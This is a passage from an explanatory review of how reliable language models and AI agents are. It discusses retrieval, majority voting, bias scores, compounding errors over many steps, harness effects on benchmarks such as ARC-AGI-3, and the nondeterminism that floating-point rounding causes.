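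The objection is weaker for facts, because retrieval can supply those that were missing from the training text and those that the model saw in training but did not retain. When Singh and colleagues filled the datastore with text from a model's own training data, retrieval still provided 72% to 92% of the gain it provided with new text. In one example, a model gave the minimum age for buying a BB gun as 5, then changed its answer to 18 after it was given a passage that mentioned the age limit.

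Retrieval helped little with mathematics problems, which usually contain all the facts needed to solve them. A larger datastore cannot supply a missing step in the calculation. For these problems, the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings.

### More right answers without more reliability

More tries can raise the chance that a model answers correctly at least once while lowering the chance that it answers correctly every time. If a model is right on 90% of independent tries, ten tries almost certainly include a right answer, but all ten are right only 35% of the time. The chance of at least one right answer matters to someone with a perfect checker to pick it out, while the chance that all ten are right matters more to someone who needs the same correct answer on every run.

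Mehta tested whether voting also makes the written reasoning more faithful. "Faithful" here means that the reasoning affected the answer, not that a source supports it. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples. For each sample, Mehta also asked for the answer without reasoning and counted the reasoning as faithful if the two answers differed. The table gives accuracy after the vote and the share of samples counted as faithful.

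| Model | Accuracy, 1 / 5 / 20 samples | Faithful share, 1 / 5 / 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 54% / 51% / 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74% / 74% | 27% / 89% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 44% / 48% / 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 26% / 21% / 22% |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model and that Claude "overthinks" when it produces several answers. The design can't support that explanation, because each sample is a separate run that does not use the others. The faithful share is an average over all samples, so drawing more should make it more precise without raising or lowering it. A jump from 27% to 89% therefore points to a fault in the measurement or a change in the model service between runs.

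The accuracy figures also look doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 98% of the same grade-school problems, so the 78% scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude may partly reflect correct answers that the software failed to read. GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was the only statistically significant change in accuracy.

The measure is crude, because a model can solve an easy problem without writing anything and still describe a sound method when asked. Mehta also averaged the samples that agree with the winning answer together with those that do not, but a study would have to compare the two groups to learn whether voting favors faithful reasoning.

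*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the study of reasoning budgets mentioned earlier, is better designed. It tests whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's decision, which is close to testing order invariance. Its 30 management scenarios cover six human biases, with five scenarios for each. The biases include anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate toward it, and framing, in which the same choice looks different when described in terms of gains or losses.

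Each scenario has a neutral version and one with the biasing detail, and a model answers each version ten times on a scale with $n$ options. If the average answers are $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$, the bias score is

$$s = d\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen so that a positive score is a shift in the human direction. A score of zero means that the detail had no effect on average.

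Across four model families, the size of the shift was on average 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). This result is consistent with no difference or a small increase in bias, and it makes a large benefit from reasoning unlikely.

The evidence on reasoning length is weaker because the token limits often failed to control it. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens at each of the three nonzero limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged over 1,000 even when the limit was zero. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded as intended, but its average rose just from 437 to 620 tokens as the nonzero limit increased eightfold. The finding that bias did not reliably decline is therefore based on the number of tokens each model actually used, and it provides little evidence about reasoning beyond about 3,400 tokens.

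Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing moved the models' answers the opposite way, with a score of −0.34. A test for only human-like errors would have missed this sensitivity to wording.

A small change to the prompt may have reduced anchoring more than extra reasoning did. When the prompt included an instruction to restate every number before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios where this was tested. The average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and with five scenarios it could still be due to chance.

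## Agents and running conditions

Agents carry out a task over many steps, inside software called a harness or scaffold. The harness supplies what the model sees at each step, runs the tools the model calls, and ends the task. Every step is another chance for an unstable or ungrounded answer, and the harness adds inference choices that don't arise when a model answers a single question.

### How errors add up over many steps

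Majumdar's calculation for long answers also applies to tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | nearly 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

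The multi-step web tasks described earlier, in which reordering the options led agents to take different paths, roughly fit this arithmetic. But a different path isn't always wrong, and real tasks depart from its assumptions in other ways.

Errors may be concentrated in certain tasks. If the success rate per step is 100% in half of all 100-step tasks and 98% in the other half, the average is 99%, but 57% of the tasks succeed, compared with 37% if the rate were 99% in every task.

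Recovery matters more. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps, the chance of success becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n.$$

With a per-step success rate of $p = 0.99$ and a repair rate of $r = 0.9$, a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. That repair rate is realistic for some errors. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of agent runs on office and software tasks and found that the agents recovered from 89.8% of the tool errors. Of 1,400 runs that earned full credit, 403 contained an error of some kind.

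Unlike most failed tool calls, an omission often produces no error message. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded a participant's revised resume but not a declaration that was still valid. It then recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. Its later check passed because it covered only the files Luna had selected, not the original list of attachments. A check stops an error from compounding only if it compares the work with something the error has not already affected.

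### Reliability in 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped another 24 airline tasks that contained errors and ran every remaining task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

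Their twelve measures fall into four groups: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. Outcome consistency is the average of $(2s-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $s$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task with five runs scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

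Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways of solving a task. That is plausible, but the consistency formula could also produce this result. A model with a 5% chance of completing each task has an underlying score of 0.81, because it nearly always fails. A better model with a 50% chance has a score of 0. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% therefore lowers the score even if nothing else changes. Comparing small and large models on tasks where they succeed equally often would help distinguish the two explanations.

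Reasoning models did not accept a temperature setting and ran at their default temperatures, so some of their variation may come from random sampling. They were still more reliable overall than models without reasoning, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, with a maximum of 1. Most models scored near 1 when tools failed at random or data formats changed, but their scores differed more when the instructions were reworded. Like the position gap, these ratios compare averages, so opposite changes can cancel out.

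Better calibration did not always make failures easier to identify. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Models' confidence generally became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, according to a language model that judged the transcripts, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

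The study can't isolate the effect of size. The three companies keep parameter counts private, so a "larger" model here means a higher product tier. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models specifically for calibration and safety. Each benchmark also used a single harness, so a model's low score may partly reflect a poor fit with that harness.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

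ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a player solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this run used a provider adapter and that the same model scored 70.3% in the standard harness.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives more detail about the previous version. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long, a step called compaction.

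| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without it at maximum effort. The run with the adapter also cost slightly less, about $23,500 instead of $26,100. Retained reasoning presumably explains little of the gain when reasoning is off, so compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles history must also matter.

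OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness also differed from the model's training conditions. Tree attention similarly reduced accuracy when researchers added it to a model trained without it.

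The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both harnesses. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal. In ARC Prize's results table, where both scores apparently come from adapters, Astra leads 100% to 97.7%.

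These games give an unusually clean example of a capable model performing badly because the software withheld information the model had already worked out. They don't test order sensitivity or faithfulness to a document.

Large differences also occur in programming tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs: 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a smaller programming test, it cites gaps of up to nearly 48 points for a single model.

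### Dividing the variation between model and harness

Single cases like these may have attracted attention because the gaps were large. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran every combination of five open models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. All the models had the same time limit and ran on the same serving software. The researchers then split each average score into parts:

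$$\bar y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, and $\beta_h$ is the effect of harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ measures how well that model and harness suit each other, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the deviation of run $\sigma$. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%.

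The harness mattered most when models had to find a fact in a patient history too long to read at once, the task closest to grounding. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models.

| Harness | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.6 35B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 49% | 67% | 36% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 83% | 51% |
| Hermes | 57% | 78% | 68% |
| Codex | 77% | 86% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 78% | 86% | 80% |

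The largest model scores below the 35-billion-parameter Qwen in every harness, so the 58% attributed to the model does not measure the effect of size. The percentages also depend on which models are included. On this task, changing the harness moved scores less than changing the model in the analysis of all five models, but more in the analysis of only these three. Including a 1-billion-parameter model would probably increase the percentage attributed to the model.

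Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared harnesses on ten combinations of task and model, covering two kinds of task that end in an answer. In eight of them, scores on the questions that every harness had answered differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. A better harness therefore often produced answers that would otherwise have been missing, which is useful but isn't the same as making answers better grounded.

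To learn which parts of a harness matter, the researchers built their own and switched off one part at a time. They limited the input to about 65,000 tokens so that long histories would need summarizing. Without summaries, Qwen's success on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because its history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the displayed plan cut gpt-oss's success on the same tasks from 18% to almost zero but made no difference to Qwen's. The benefit of summaries depends on the input limit. The commercial and open-source harnesses used the models' full input lengths and summarized the history in only 2% to 5% of runs.

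Whether harness effects shrink as models improve depends on the measure. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Qwen3.8 27B's score varied by 39.2 points, from 25.9 to 65.1, while the other nine models' scores each varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points. In Qwen's worst harness, most of its invalid tool calls were to a file-reading tool that the harness did not have. Other models used the command line instead.

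But the share of tasks completed in full stayed sensitive to the harness. It ranged from 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average score, and from 22% to 36% for GLM-5.3. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, and run-to-run variation alone could produce an average spread of up to about 7 points among seven equally good harnesses. GLM's wider range is therefore stronger evidence of sensitivity to the harness than Sol's.

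The ARC-AGI-3 gap of about 30 points for a much stronger model may not contradict the correlation. Yao and colleagues compared complete products, all designed to preserve an agent's progress in some way. A capable model can work around an unfamiliar tool more easily than recover information the harness has deleted.

### Settings that change rankings

Giving every model the same harness seems to make a comparison fair. In the formula above, the difference between models 1 and 2 in harness $h$, ignoring run-to-run variation, is

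$$(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1h} - \gamma_{2h}).$$

When models are compared under the same harness, the harness's general effect, $\beta_h$, cancels, but the interaction between model and harness remains. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about agent leaderboards. Shifts that affect all models equally drop out of same-condition comparisons, but model rankings are less reliable than they look when analysts attribute every difference between model-harness pairs to the models.

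*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o's ranking changed with the harness mode. On 15 customer-service tasks, it tied with Claude Sonnet in one mode and finished last of three models in another. It solved between 6 and 10 tasks, depending on the mode. With so few tasks, some of this variation may be chance.

Settings can also change the ranking of models that answer single questions. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under up to 48 combinations of prompt template, token selection, number of examples and scoring method. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six rankings of the three models occurred. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the choice of model mattered more than the settings. Rankings of models this similar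 in size change easily, so the result doesn't imply that settings could put a 1-billion-parameter model ahead of a frontier one.

The same study ran Qwen2.5 7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and the model's TruthfulQA scores differed by 21.7 points. One package compared the probabilities of whole answers and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, so they did not measure quite the same thing. Two published scores for the same model and benchmark can therefore differ by more than many increases in model size would produce.

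### Rounding at temperature zero

Answers can change even when the model, prompt and harness stay the same, partly because computers round their sums. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the whole numbers just above 256 are 256, 258 and 260. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and so

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums into parts. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

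The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, even at temperature zero. Every later token then depends on the changed text. Long reasoning makes such a change more likely. If rounding changed one token choice in 10,000, about 39% of 5,000-token answers would diverge somewhere, though many would still reach the same conclusion.

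With 16-bit arithmetic and the most probable token always chosen, changes in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs altered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

Calculating with 32-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller, but storing the weights that way doubles the memory they need, from about 14 to 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation avoids the extra memory but not the extra computing time. Software can also add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes it somewhat slower. Someone testing their own model can fix the hardware and batch size, but a customer of a closed model generally can't.

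These fixes make outputs repeatable, but not necessarily reliable. A model can invent the same dissertation title every time, and an agent that fails a task in all five runs gets the maximum score for outcome consistency. Repeatability also does not remove order sensitivity, since a model can always give the same answer for one order of the options and a different answer for another.

Repeatability is still useful to testers because if the same input always gives the same output, the noise floor is zero and one run per order is enough to detect a flip. But repeatability can also hide uncertainty. When a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, repeated sampling reveals the near-tie, while a fully repeatable system returns the more likely answer every time.
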